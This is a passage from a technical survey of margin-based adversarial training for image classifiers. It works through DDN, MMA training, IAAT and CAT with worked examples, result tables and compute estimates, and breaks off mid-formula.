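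A DDN step can improve a perturbation's direction and length together, as the linear classifier from the earlier sections shows. With w = (3, 4) and x = (2, 1), the L2 margin is 2. Suppose the current perturbation is (0, −2.5), which just reaches the boundary at (2, −1.5). The loss gradient points along −w, so a step with α = 1 adds (−0.6, −0.8) and gives (−0.6, −3.3). Because (2, −1.5) counts as misclassified, the target norm falls from 2.5 to 2.375 with γ = 0.05. Rescaling to that norm gives a perturbation of about (−0.42, −2.34). The classifier's score there is about −0.62, so the point is still misclassified. The step turned the perturbation towards the nearest point on the boundary, so a shorter perturbation was enough to cross it.

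The published pseudocode for the DDN attack adds each step to a running total that it never rescales, whereas the paper's text and diagram start each step from the projected point. The example follows the text.

### Why γ is 0.05

The factor γ has to be large enough for ε to travel from its starting value of 1 to the right norm within the available iterations. Rony and colleagues chose it by considering the smallest perturbation that an 8-bit image allows, a change of 1/255 in one pixel value. Because the attack rounds pixel values, ε has to fall below 1.5/255, or 3/510, to reach this perturbation. If every one of K iterations shrinks the norm, then

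$$(1-\gamma)^K<\frac{3}{510}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \gamma>1-\Big(\frac{3}{510}\Big)^{1/K}.$$

For K = 100 this gives about 0.0501, which they rounded to 0.05. Growth is less of a constraint, since the norm goes from 1 to 2.4 after only 18 multiplications by 1.05.

A larger γ would make the search coarser. Once the attack has found the best direction, the norm alternates between the two sides of the boundary, and a decrease followed by an increase multiplies it by (1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 1 − γ², or 0.9975. In the linear example (ignoring the clipping), the gradient points in the best direction from the start. The norm grows to 1.98 after 14 iterations and crosses the boundary on the 15th, at 2.079. It then falls by 0.25% every two iterations and reaches 2.002 on the 45th. The remaining 55 iterations don't improve on this, so the attack overestimates the margin by about 0.1%. On a deep network, most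 of the error will come from not finding the best direction.

Rony and colleagues are slightly inconsistent about which γ they used. In a short workshop version of the paper, they write that they used a higher γ on MNIST for runs of 100 iterations, but in the full paper they give 0.05 for every experiment and report the same MNIST results. The difference matters little for later users because Foolbox, a software library of attacks, defaults to 0.05 and 100 iterations.

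### The training recipe

For adversarial training, Rony and colleagues replaced each training image with the adversarial example that DDN found for it and minimised the cross-entropy loss on these examples alone. They ran DDN for 100 iterations at each training step and capped the L2 norm of the perturbation at 2.4 on MNIST and 1 on CIFAR-10.

The MNIST network was trained on DDN perturbations for 50 epochs. For CIFAR-10, a large image classifier called Wide ResNet-28-10 was first trained on clean images for 200 epochs. To save time, DDN was used only in the 30 epochs after that. Those 30 epochs need about 3,030 gradient computations per image, because each epoch uses 100 for the attack and one for the weight update. Training for 200 epochs with seven-step PGD would need 1,600. DDN made minimum-norm training possible, but it still took more computation than the usual fixed-epsilon training.

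Rony and colleagues intend the method to push the decision boundary away from the image at each step. They concede that it lacks the theoretical guarantees of Mądry and colleagues' formulation, but argue that PGD only approximates the worst perturbation in practice, so the two methods should be compared empirically. The derivation in the previous section supports their intuition, since reducing the loss at the nearest boundary point enlarges the margin.

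### What the cap does

Because of the cap, DDN training doesn't always use images at the boundary. If DDN finds a misclassification farther away than the cap, Rony and colleagues scale the perturbation back to the cap, where the network usually still classifies the image correctly. They don't give a rule for cases where DDN finds no misclassification. According to Ding and colleagues, who compared the method with their own, DDN then returns the clean image and the network trains on that.

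| Situation | Image used for training |
|---|---|
| The network already misclassifies the clean image | The clean image, since a perturbation of zero succeeds |
| DDN finds a misclassification within the cap | The perturbed image, just beyond the boundary |
| DDN finds a misclassification only beyond the cap | The image perturbed in the same direction, up to the cap |
| DDN finds no misclassification at any distance | The clean image |

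The last case should be rare. With 100 iterations, DDN succeeded on all 1,000 test images for the undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and with 1,000 iterations it also succeeded on every image for the DDN-trained networks. Failures would be common only if the cap applied during the search, because every image with a margin above the cap would then count as a failure. The paper describes the cap as a projection of the finished adversarial example, which supports the interpretation in the table.

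For images with margins below the cap, DDN stops just past the decision boundary. PGD with epsilon set to the cap would push these images farther past it, and a training step may then shrink the margin. For images with margins above the cap, both methods train at the same distance and differ only in direction, since PGD maximizes the loss while DDN moves toward the nearest misclassification it found.

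The second group was probably large by the end of training. The median L2 perturbation needed to fool the finished MNIST network was 2.55, above the cap of 2.4, so more than half of the test images were in the range where DDN training resembles fixed-epsilon training in L2. On CIFAR-10, about 40% of the test images had estimated margins above the cap of 1. The shares may be higher among training images, which networks tend to fit better.

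### Results against Mądry and colleagues' networks

Rony and colleagues compared their networks with two that Mądry's group had released. They attacked each image with Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool and 1,000 iterations of DDN, and kept the shortest successful perturbation.

| Data set and L2 epsilon | Undefended | Mądry and colleagues | DDN training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.5 | 40.8% | 67.3% | 87.2% |
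| MNIST, 2.0 | 9.2% | 38.6% | 74.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 0.1% | 56.1% | 67.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 0% | 24.4% | 39.9% |

The DDN-trained networks were more accurate at every epsilon that Rony and colleagues plotted. Their clean accuracy was also higher, at 99.0% against 98.5% on MNIST and 89.0% against 87.3% on CIFAR-10. The mean perturbation needed to fool them was larger, at 2.45 against 1.69 on MNIST and 0.86 against 0.66 on CIFAR-10.

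Some of the perturbations that fooled the DDN-trained MNIST network changed the digit itself, for example from a 0 to something that looks like a 6. On CIFAR-10, most of the perturbed images still looked like the originals, so robustness could still improve a lot.

Combining attacks lowered the mean distance most for the older MNIST network. DDN alone gave 1.84 and Carlini–Wagner alone gave 2.08, but taking the shorter result for each image gave 1.69. The attacks failed on different images, which suggests that a stronger attack could have lowered the estimate further. For the DDN-trained network, the best single attack gave 2.49 and the combination gave 2.45, so the reported gap between the two networks on MNIST is, if anything, too small.

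### Which norm the comparison networks had trained for

The bigger problem is the choice of baseline. Every attack in the comparison used the L2 norm. Rony and colleagues say they took the other networks from the public repositories of Mądry's group, but they don't say which norm those networks were trained for.

The networks from Mądry and colleagues that Rony and colleagues used were very probably trained in L-infinity. Ding and colleagues downloaded the networks that Mądry and colleagues had released for their MNIST and CIFAR-10 challenges, and used them only in L-infinity experiments. Under PGD, they measured robust accuracies of 89.79% on MNIST at an epsilon of 0.3 and 44.70% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, close to the 89.62% and 45.21% listed on the challenge websites. The clean accuracy of 87.3% that Rony and colleagues give for the CIFAR-10 network also matches the figure Mądry and colleagues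 reported for their network trained at 8/255 in L-infinity. Rony and colleagues may have picked different files from the same repositories, but nothing in their paper suggests it.

If so, only one side of the comparison was trained in the norm used for the test. An L2 budget of 1.5 on MNIST lets an attacker turn two pixels from black to white, since the norm of that change is √2, or about 1.41. Training at an L-infinity epsilon of 0.3 never changes a pixel by more than 0.3. The gaps of 20 and 11.5 percentage points therefore combine the effects of minimum-norm training and of training in the test norm, and these experiments can't separate the two.

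The networks also differed in other ways: on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a deeper and slightly modified Wide ResNet, and Rony and colleagues started from a network already trained on clean images. A fair test of the minimum-norm idea would keep the architecture and training schedule the same and replace DDN with L2 PGD, with epsilon set to the cap used for DDN. Ding and colleagues later came closer to this by evaluating the downloaded DDN networks alongside PGD networks they had trained in L2.

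Some evidence for DDN training doesn't depend on this baseline. In *NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge*, Rony and Hafemann describe their entry to a competition in which attackers had no direct access to the defenders' networks. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on 64-by-64 photographs, with DDN perturbations capped at a norm of 1. It came third among the robust models. That is a good result against real opponents, though the ranking also reflects the choice of architecture and the pretraining.

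### Faster versions of DDN

Later work on minimum-norm attacks has mostly tried to reduce the number of iterations. Liu and Cao (2021), in *Self-adaptive Norm Update for Faster Gradient-based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, pointed out that DDN's fixed γ wastes steps. In the linear example, the attack fails at a norm of 1.980, succeeds at 2.079, and then tries 1.975. This last iteration achieves nothing because a larger norm has just failed in the same direction.

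Their attack adjusts γ at each step, increasing it if the last two images were on the same side of the boundary, to reach the boundary sooner, and reducing it if they were on opposite sides. If γ had dropped to 0.04 in the example, the third norm would have been 1.996, between the norms of the failure and the success. Without this adjustment, the attack is the same as DDN.

Liu and Cao report finding perturbations as short as DDN's or shorter in up to 30% fewer iterations. Training on these perturbations took about 20% less time than training on DDN's and produced networks that were about as robust on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

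Another successor, Fast Minimum-Norm, extends DDN to other Lp norms. Until it finds its first misclassification, it sets the target norm from a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary instead of growing it by a fixed factor. It also reduces γ over the run. Rony and colleagues had noticed that reducing γ improved DDN's results, but they left this change out because they considered it tuning to a particular network and data set.

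### Training on DeepFool examples

Training on minimum-norm perturbations is older than DDN. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) introduced DeepFool, the first of the fast attacks, and fine-tuned networks on its examples. When there are more than two classes, each DeepFool step linearly estimates the distance to every wrong class and moves towards the closest one.

DeepFool tends to overshoot for two reasons. It stops at the first misclassified point, which may be well past the boundary. It also takes the shortest step from the current point, not from the original image, so if the steps change direction, their sum isn't the shortest route. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) measured both effects on a CIFAR-10 network. DeepFool's perturbations usually still fooled the network after being shortened by nearly 10%, and many were far from perpendicular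 to the boundary.

DeepFool overestimates the distance to the decision boundary much more on some networks than on others. On Rony and colleagues' small undefended CIFAR-10 network, its mean norm was 0.180, against 0.150 for DDN. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, its mean norm was 4.96, while the shortest perturbations from the three attacks averaged 1.69. In training, an error that large would make many vulnerable images appear to have wide margins. With a cap of 2.4, the method would often train at the cap even when the boundary was much closer, losing its main advantage over a fixed epsilon.

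SuperDeepFool adds a correction to the direction. After DeepFool has crossed the boundary with a perturbation r, the attack computes the gradient g of the difference between the two classes' scores there, and keeps only the part of r that lies along g:

$$r\;\leftarrow\;\frac{r\cdot g}{\|g\|_2^2}\,g .$$

If the boundary is flat, this makes r perpendicular to it. In the linear example, applying the formula to the perturbation (0, −2.5) gives (−10/25)·(3, 4) = (−1.2, −1.6), which is the shortest successful perturbation. DDN needs many small turns to reach it. On a curved boundary, the corrected point may be on the wrong side, so the attack runs DeepFool again and repeats the correction.

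Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tried several ways of alternating DeepFool steps with corrections on CIFAR-10. Plain DeepFool found perturbations with a median norm of 0.15, using 14 gradient computations. One DeepFool step followed by one correction gave 0.13 with 22 computations, while one step followed by three corrections was worse, at 0.14 with 26. The best version ran DeepFool until it caused a misclassification before each single correction, and reached 0.10 with 32. They speculate that repeated corrections shorten the perturbation so much that they undo DeepFool's progress towards the boundary.

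This attack uses 32 gradient computations, about a third as many as DDN with 100 iterations, although the count could rise on a robust network with more distant boundaries. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also used it for adversarial training and report state-of-the-art robustness to minimal L2 perturbations. A network scores higher on that measure when fooling it takes larger perturbations overall, so the measure fits the aim of enlarging margins, but it doesn't determine accuracy at any particular epsilon.

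## Max-margin adversarial training, step by step

Rony and colleagues began with a fast attack and trained on the images it produced. Ding and colleagues, who presented MMA training at ICLR 2020, began instead with an objective for the margins, then replaced the parts that gradient descent can't handle with parts it can.

### The objective

At any moment in training, the network classifies some of the training images correctly (the set S⁺) and the others wrongly (the set S⁻). The objective treats the two sets differently:

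$$\min_\theta\;\Big[\sum_{i\in S^+}h_i+\beta\sum_{k\in S^-}J_k\Big],\qquad h_i=\max(d_{\max}-d_i,\,0).$$

Here $d_i$ is the margin of image i, $J_k$ is an ordinary classification loss on the unperturbed image k, and β sets the balance between the two sums. The first sum is a hinge loss. Each correctly classified image adds the amount by which its margin falls short of d_max, or zero if its margin is at least d_max.

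The four images from the first section have margins of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.3. If d_max is 1, the second and third images add 0.8 and 0.5 to the total loss, the fourth adds nothing, and the misclassified first image adds β times its classification loss. Increasing the margin of 0.2 by 0.1 lowers the total by the same amount as increasing the margin of 0.5 by 0.1, so below d_max the hinge does not favor the more vulnerable image.

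Misclassified images need a separate term because their margin is zero and stays zero when the weights change slightly, so it has no useful gradient. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Patent 3060144 Summary*, a patent application for the method, that the only way to give such an image a margin is to reduce its loss until the network classifies it correctly.

The threshold d_max has the same units as a training epsilon, but it doesn't set the perturbation size for every image. If d_max is 32/255 in L-infinity and an image has a margin of 5/255, training perturbs the image by about 5/255, not 32/255. A CIFAR-10 network that Ding and colleagues trained with this d_max reached a clean accuracy of about 84%. Their fixed-epsilon network trained at 24/255 from the start reached only 10.9%.

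### A smoother loss

The margin gradient derived earlier calls for lowering the loss at the nearest boundary point. The loss in that derivation was the highest wrong score minus the true class's score. In practice, its gradients were unstable. When two wrong classes are close to tying for the highest score, a tiny change in the image can switch which of them counts, and the gradient jumps. The loss also ignores all the other wrong classes. Ding and colleagues therefore used the soft logit margin loss, which includes every wrong score:

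$$s(x)=\log\sum_{j\ne y}\exp\big(f_j(x)\big)-f_y(x).$$

This is the soft version mentioned earlier. It exceeds the original loss by at most log(K − 1) for K classes, because the sum of the K − 1 exponentials is at most K − 1 times the largest one.

The size of the gap depends on how many wrong classes score close to the highest-scoring one. Suppose the true class scores 5, one wrong class scores 3, and the other eight score −3. The original loss is −2 and the soft loss is about −1.98. If all nine wrong classes score 3, the original loss is still −2, but the soft loss is about 0.2. The network classifies this second image correctly, but by the soft measure the image is past the boundary and has no margin.

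The distance at which the soft loss reaches zero is thus only a lower bound on the margin. For a trained network, the bound is probably tight for most images, since near a boundary one wrong class usually scores well above the others. Early in training, when the network spreads its probability over many classes, the bound may be very loose.

### Cross-entropy at the boundary point

The second substitution replaces the soft loss with cross-entropy in the weight update. This changes less than it might seem to, because cross-entropy is a function of the soft loss:

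$$L_{CE}(x)=\log\big(1+e^{s(x)}\big),\qquad \nabla L_{CE}=(1-p_y)\,\nabla s,$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives the true class. The two gradients therefore differ only in length. At a point where s is zero, $p_y$ is exactly one half, so cross-entropy halves the gradient. It does so for every image, and the effect is the same as halving the learning rate.

Training then minimises

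$$L_{MMA}=\sum_{i\in S^+_\theta,\;d_i<d_{\max}}L_{CE}(x_i+\delta_i^*,y_i)\;+\sum_{j\in S^-_\theta}L_{CE}(x_j,y_j),$$

in which $\delta_i^*$ is the shortest perturbation that brings the soft loss up to zero. The hinge survives only as the condition $d_i<d_{\max}$ on the first sum, and β has become 1.

At an exact boundary point, the cross-entropy is log 2, or about 0.69, regardless of the margin. The loss value is therefore a poor measure of progress. An image's margin can double without changing its term in the loss, which disappears only when the margin passes d_max.

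$L_{MMA}$ also drops the division by the slope of the loss at each boundary point, which is a more serious change. In the patent application, Ding and colleagues say that the nearest boundary point is enough for a step of gradient descent because the step size can be tuned. As explained earlier, tuning the step size makes up for the missing division with one image but not with a batch.

When changing a weight lowers the loss for one image and raises it for another, the missing factor can reverse the direction of the update. Suppose the loss has a slope of 5 at the first image's boundary point and 0.5 at the second's. Increasing the weight would lower the loss at the first point by 0.10 and raise it at the second by 0.05. The total loss would fall by 0.05, so training increases the weight. The first margin grows by 0.10/5 = 0.02, but the second shrinks by 0.05/0.5 = 0.10, so the average margin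 falls. Dividing each image's loss gradient by its slope would have made training decrease the weight instead.

Xu and colleagues therefore describe MMA training as minimising a uniform average of cross-entropy over the nearest adversarial examples, which raises the average margin only indirectly. Their criticism is mathematically fair, but how much it matters in practice depends on how much the slopes vary within a batch and how often images conflict.

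### Searching for the boundary point

All of this requires a way to find the nearest boundary point. Ding and colleagues built one from ordinary PGD and called it Adaptive Norm PGD (AN-PGD). It takes an image and a starting perturbation size, and works as follows.

1. Run PGD with the starting size as its epsilon, giving a perturbation δ₁.
2. If the network still classifies the perturbed image correctly, the boundary must be farther out. Search along the direction of δ₁, between its own length and a maximum.
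3. If the network is wrong, the line has already crossed the boundary. Search between zero and the length of δ₁.
4. Halve the chosen interval repeatedly, keeping the half in which the soft loss changes from negative to positive.
5. Return the perturbation in that direction at the length where the soft loss is approximately zero.

For CIFAR-10 they used 10 steps of PGD followed by 10 halvings, and set the maximum at 1.05 times d_max.

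The linear classifier from the earlier sections illustrates the halving, this time in L-infinity. With w = (3, 4) and x = (2, 1), the L-infinity margin is 10/7, or about 1.429. There are only two classes, so there is one wrong score and the soft loss equals the original loss. Suppose d_max is 2, which makes the maximum size 2.1, and the starting size is 1. PGD lowers both coordinates by 1 and reaches (1, 0), where the loss is −3. The classifier still classifies this point correctly, so the search covers sizes from 1 to 2.1. At size η in this direction, the loss is 7η − 10.

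| Halving | Size tried | Loss there | Interval kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.550 | 0.850 | 1.000 to 1.550 |
| 2 | 1.275 | −1.075 | 1.275 to 1.550 |
| 3 | 1.413 | −0.113 | 1.413 to 1.550 |
| 4 | 1.481 | 0.369 | 1.413 to 1.481 |
| 5 | 1.447 | 0.128 | 1.413 to 1.447 |

After ten halvings the interval is 1.1/1024 wide, or about 0.001, which is far more precise than training needs.

Halving corrects only the length of the perturbation, not its direction. In this example PGD's direction was exactly right, as it always is for a linear classifier. If the attack had gone straight down instead, it would have reached the boundary at a size of 2.5. The search would have ended at its maximum of 2.1 without finding a boundary point, and more halvings would not have improved the estimate. On a deep network, the accuracy of the estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the PGD steps.

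A poor direction can make the estimate longer than the true margin, while the soft loss can make it shorter, because it reaches zero before the network's answer changes. The pseudocode also chooses the search interval by whether the network's answer is correct, but then halves that interval to find the zero of the soft loss. These two criteria can disagree. If the true class still has the highest probability at the end of the PGD run, but that probability is only 40%, the soft loss is already positive there. The search then moves outwards, although the crossing lies behind it, and typically ends up back at the PGD point. This should do little damage, because the PGD point is then only somewhat past the point where the soft loss is zero.

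### Why the attack remembers a size for each image

AN-PGD takes its starting size for each training image from a stored list. Each value in the list is the length of the perturbation that the search found the last time the image appeared in training. All images begin with the same small value.

Storing the sizes saves time and improves the direction PGD finds. PGD and a minimum-norm attack generally search for different points, but the two problems have the same solution when PGD's epsilon equals the margin. PGD is therefore likely to find a better direction when its starting size is closer to the true margin.

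An image with a single pixel value shows how the method can correct an overestimate of the margin. Suppose the loss at the image is −1. To the left, it rises by 1 per unit of distance and reaches zero at the margin, a distance of 1. To the right, it stays at −1 up to a distance of 1.25, then rises by 4 per unit and reaches zero at 1.5. At a remembered size of 2, the loss is 1 on the left and 2 on the right, so a perfect PGD attack goes right and the search returns 1.5. The next attack uses a size of 1.5, where the loss is 0.5 on the left and 0 on the right, so it goes left and the search returns the true margin of 1.

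More generally, while the remembered size exceeds the margin, a perfect attack crosses the boundary, and the search along that line returns a shorter perturbation. PGD isn't a perfect attack, however. Each image also normally comes up only once per epoch, and the weights change in between, so the remembered size is a good guess only if the margin hasn't changed much.

In the patent application, Ding and colleagues also describe repeating the search within a single training step, using the result of one search to generate another, closer adversarial example. This takes more computation. One version of their system trains on the result of the second search and falls back on the first when computing resources are short. The repetition presumably includes a fresh PGD attack at the new size, since searching the same line twice would find the same point.

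### The added clean loss

A network trained on $L_{MMA}$ alone turned out to have a very flat loss around its images. To see this, Ding and colleagues took 50 training images and 50 test images, ran PGD on each at 8/255, and kept the perturbations that failed to fool the network. They then plotted the loss at nine evenly spaced points between each original image and its perturbed version. The curves for a network called OMMA-32 were flatter than those for a network with fixed-epsilon training at 8/255. (OMMA is the name for training on $L_{MMA}$ alone, and the number is d_max in units of 1/255.)

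This outcome is unsurprising given the objective. A correctly classified image contributes to the loss only through its boundary point, where the true class has a probability of one half. No term in $L_{MMA}$ rewards a much higher probability at the image itself. If the probability is 60% at the image and 50% at the boundary, the loss barely changes in between, so PGD has little gradient to follow. The training attack then finds poor directions and overestimates the margins. Some images may drop out of the training objective because their estimated margins exceed d_max, although a longer attack could find a much nearer boundary point.

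To make the surface steeper, Ding and colleagues added ordinary cross-entropy on the unperturbed images:

$$L=\tfrac13\sum_{j}L_{CE}(x_j,y_j)+\tfrac23\,L_{MMA}.$$

The first sum runs over all images, whether or not the network classifies them correctly. By the formula given earlier, its effect on an image is proportional to 1 − $p_y$, so it is forty times as strong at $p_y$ = 60% as at 99%, other things being equal. Among correctly classified images, the effect is therefore strongest on those the network is unsure about. Training with this loss gives the network called MMA-32, for which most of the plotted curves tilted more and the losses at the perturbed images were lower.

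One would expect a clean loss to improve clean accuracy at the expense of robustness. It did the reverse. Clean accuracy was about 86.1% for OMMA-32 and 84.4% for MMA-32, while robust accuracy, averaged over eight L-infinity epsilons from 4/255 to 32/255, was 21.1% for OMMA-32 and 22.5% for MMA-32. (The paper's appendix quotes 28.36% and 29.39% as the average robust accuracies, but according to its own results those averages include clean accuracy.)

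The flat surface could explain this. If the clean loss makes the training attack stronger, the network trains on harder images, which usually lowers clean accuracy and raises robustness. The plots are good evidence that the surface became steeper, but the evidence that this made the network more robust is weaker. The average gain is 1.4 percentage points, and with a second random seed OMMA-32 was ahead at 8/255. OMMA-32 also ranked higher when the test used only attacks based on each network's own gradients, without examples transferred from other networks. That last result seems at first to count against the clean loss, but a flat surface could hinder a gradient attack during testing as it does during training.

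### One minibatch

The example below follows one full training step with the final loss, using four invented images. Perturbation sizes are in L-infinity, in units of 1/255. With d_max set to 32, the search stops at 33.6.

| Image | Network's answer | Remembered size | PGD at that size | Search interval | New remembered size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wrong | 10 | Not run | None | 10 |
| B | Right | 6 | Fails | 6 to 33.6 | 9 |
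| C | Right | 14 | Succeeds | 0 to 14 | 11 |
| D | Right | 30 | Fails | 30 to 33.6 | 33.6 |

The step first runs the network on all four images to find which ones it misclassifies. A is misclassified, so it skips the attack and keeps its stored size. The other three go through AN-PGD, each starting from its own stored size, which the search result then replaces.

The attack finds no boundary for D anywhere in the interval. The loss is negative at each halving, so the search moves outwards every time and ends at the maximum, 33.6. This is greater than d_max, which is 32, so D's perturbed image drops out of the loss. Because the maximum is set slightly above d_max, a failed search gives a size that excludes the image, without a special rule.

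The loss for the minibatch is then

$$L=L_{CE}(x_A)+\tfrac13\big[L_{CE}(x_B)+L_{CE}(x_C)+L_{CE}(x_D)\big]+\tfrac23\big[L_{CE}(x_B+\delta_B)+L_{CE}(x_C+\delta_C)\big].$$

A has a weight of 1, with a third from the clean loss and two thirds from $L_{MMA}$. B and C also have a total weight of 1, most of it at the boundary. D has only the third from the clean loss, and if the network is confident about D, even that produces almost no gradient. One gradient step on the combined loss updates the network's weights, and training moves on to the next minibatch.

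The next time D comes up in training, the attack runs on it again, now starting from a size of 33.6. If the boundary has moved closer by then and the attack finds it, D's boundary point returns to the loss. The number of images used in margin training can therefore rise and fall as the network learns.

### Differences from DDN training

MMA training and DDN training use the same basic idea, and both train on the clean image when the network misclassifies it. The patent application lists DDN as an attack that could replace AN-PGD. But the two methods differ when the decision boundary is far from the image or hard to find.

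| | DDN training | MMA training |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary within the limit | Image just past the boundary | Image at the soft boundary (weight 2/3) and clean image (1/3) |
| Boundary found beyond the limit | Perturbed image, pulled back to the cap | Clean image (1/3) |
| No boundary found | Clean image | Clean image (1/3) |
| Starting size of the attack | 1 for every image | Last size found for that image |
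| Norms | L2 | Any Lp norm with p ≥ 1 |

The most important difference between DDN and MMA training is how they treat images far from the decision boundary. In DDN training, an image whose margin exceeds the cap still contributes a perturbed image at full weight. In MMA training, an image whose margin exceeds d_max contributes only a clean term with a small weight, and the rest of the training focuses on images with margins below d_max. Rony and colleagues' cap limits the size of the perturbation, whereas d_max is a target for the margin, so setting both to 1 would give quite different training even with the same attack.

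The training images differ near the boundary too. DDN returns an image that the network misclassifies. At the soft boundary, the true class has probability one half and the other classes share the rest, so the network usually still classifies the image correctly. The soft and real boundaries coincide only when a single other class has all of the remaining probability.

The attack determines which norms each training method can use. DDN rescales the gradient and the perturbation by their L2 lengths, so training in another norm requires a different attack. AN-PGD works in any norm that PGD does, because its bisection step only changes the length of the perturbation PGD found. Ding and colleagues trained networks in both L-infinity and L2, so they could test the method at the usual L-infinity epsilon of 8/255.

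### The cost of a training step

Ding and colleagues give no running times for MMA training, but one can count the forward and backward passes it requires. A forward pass computes the network's scores, and a backward pass computes a gradient from them. Each PGD step needs one of each, while a halving needs only a forward pass because it checks only the value of the loss.

| Part of the step | Fixed-epsilon training, 10-step PGD | MMA training |
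|---|---|---|
| Sorting the minibatch | None | 1 forward |
| PGD | 10 forward, 10 backward | 10 forward, 10 backward |
| Checking the PGD result | None | 1 forward |
| Halving | None | 10 forward |
| Weight update | 1 forward, 1 backward | 2 forward, 2 backward |
| Total | 11 forward, 11 backward | 24 forward, 12 backward |

The weight update takes two forward and two backward passes because the loss includes both the clean image and the perturbed one. By a common rule of thumb, a backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes. Fixed-epsilon training then takes the equivalent of 33 forward passes per image and MMA training 48, about 45% more. If forward and backward passes take the same amount of computation, MMA training takes about 64% more. By the first estimate, MMA training takes twice as much computation per training step as the seven-step PGD training that Mądry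 and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

These figures are upper limits for MMA training because misclassified images skip the attack, and images beyond d_max skip the second half of the weight update. An efficient program could also reuse the sorting pass for the clean loss. The stored sizes take very little memory, since CIFAR-10 needs only 50,000 numbers.

DDN training with 100 iterations needs 101 forward and 101 backward passes, equivalent to 303 forward passes. MMA training therefore takes about a sixth of the compute per step, mostly because it starts from a stored perturbation size and needs only 10 gradient computations instead of 100. This comparison doesn't measure which attack finds shorter perturbations, and total compute also depends on the number of steps. Rony and colleagues used DDN for only 30 epochs on CIFAR-10, while MMA training may need additional epochs, according to the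 patent application.

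## Choosing a perturbation size for each example by trial

MMA training stores a perturbation size for each image, but only to start its search for the boundary. Several other methods also store a size for each image and use it as that image's epsilon. They attack the image at roughly that size during training, raise the size if the attack fails, and keep or lower it if the attack succeeds.

### Instance adaptive adversarial training

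Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) worked in parallel with Ding and colleagues, but their aim was to recover the clean accuracy that fixed-epsilon training loses. Their paper, *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, shows a CIFAR-10 image of a bird that a perturbation of 8/255 turns into something like a deer. A network that learns to classify everything within that distance as a bird will misclassify some real deer.

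They also write that the regions within 8/255 of images from different classes overlap. Risse and colleagues measured distances that rule this out for the actual CIFAR-10 images, so the argument depends on how many perturbed images really look like another class.

Their method, IAAT, works as follows on CIFAR-10.

1. For a warm-up of 5 or 10 epochs, depending on the network, attack every image at 8/255, as in fixed-epsilon training.
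2. After that, run 10-step PGD on each image at its stored size plus γ. If the network still classifies the image correctly, the larger size becomes the candidate.
3. If PGD fools the network, run it again at the stored size. The candidate is the stored size if the network is right this time, and the stored size minus γ if it is wrong.
4. Move the stored size a tenth of the way towards the candidate.
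5. Run PGD at the new size and train on the result. If the network misclassifies the clean image, train on the clean image instead.

Balaji and colleagues set γ to 1.9/255, so the smoothing in step 4 limits the change in perturbation size to 0.19/255 per epoch. The table shows the sizes for two invented images, an easy one with a margin of 15/255 and a hard one with a margin of 5/255, assuming a perfect attack and constant margins. Sizes are in units of 1/255, and both images start at 8 after the warm-up.

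| Epoch after warm-up | Easy image: trial attacks | New size | Hard image: trial attacks | New size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.90 fails | 8.19 | 9.90 and 8.00 succeed | 7.81 |
| 2 | 10.09 fails | 8.38 | 9.71 and 7.81 succeed | 7.62 |
| 3 | 10.28 fails | 8.57 | 9.52 and 7.62 succeed | 7.43 |
| 16 | 12.75 fails | 11.04 | 7.05 and 5.15 succeed | 4.96 |
| 17 | 12.94 fails | 11.23 | 6.86 succeeds, 4.96 fails | 4.96 |
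| 28 | 15.03 succeeds, 13.13 fails | 13.13 | 6.86 succeeds, 4.96 fails | 4.96 |

The hard image's perturbation size stays above its margin for the first 15 epochs, then shrinks to just below it. The easy image's size grows but stops almost 1.9 short of its margin. In the real experiments, the margins also change, and the average size on CIFAR-10 settled at about 11/255, with some images well above 8/255 and others below it.

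Balaji and colleagues tested with 1,000 steps of PGD at 8/255 and two random restarts. CIFAR-100 is a set of similar images in 100 classes.

| Data set and network | Clean, fixed epsilon | Clean, IAAT | Robust, fixed epsilon | Robust, IAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 87.3% | 42.4% | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 86.9% | 91.3% | 44.8% | 46.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.1% | 63.9% | 19.9% | 17.1% |
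| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 59.6% | 68.8% | 25.5% | 24.4% |

Clean accuracy rose by 4 to 9 percentage points, and robust accuracy fell slightly in three cases out of four. Elsewhere, the paper gives a clean accuracy of 90.7% for the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. A smaller fixed epsilon also raises clean accuracy, so Balaji and colleagues trained networks at fixed values from 1/255 to 8/255. IAAT gave a better combination of clean and robust accuracy than any of them.

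The one gain in robustness is doubtful. When Balaji and colleagues also attacked each network with adversarial examples made on an independently trained copy, the IAAT-trained Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 scored 58.2%, compared with 62.8% for fixed-epsilon training.

### Changing the label along with the size

IAAT needs two or three runs of PGD per image at every step, which is more gradient computation than MMA training. Customized Adversarial Training (*CAT*; Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by using the same attack for the trial and for training. Every image starts with a perturbation size of zero, and PGD attacks it at its stored size plus η, which is 0.005 (about 1.3/255). The stored size rises by η if the attack fails, up to a cap of 8/255, and otherwise stays the same. The network trains on the image that the attack produced in either case.

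An image that withstands every attack reaches the cap on its seventh visit. Sizes never decrease, so an image's size can remain too large after the decision boundary moves closer to it.

Cheng and colleagues give some evidence that a large epsilon does harm even when the network can fit it. They trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 at fixed L-infinity epsilons of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 and tested all three networks at 0.01. Robust accuracy on the training images was above 99% each time, but on the test images it fell from 69.8% to 69.1% and then 66.0% as the training epsilon rose.

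CAT also softens the label. If a perturbation brings an image to the boundary between two classes, they argue, a good classifier should give each class a probability of one half, so training it to be certain is a mistake. The target for each image is

$$\tilde y_i=(1-c\,\varepsilon_i)\,y_i+c\,\varepsilon_i\,u_i ,$$

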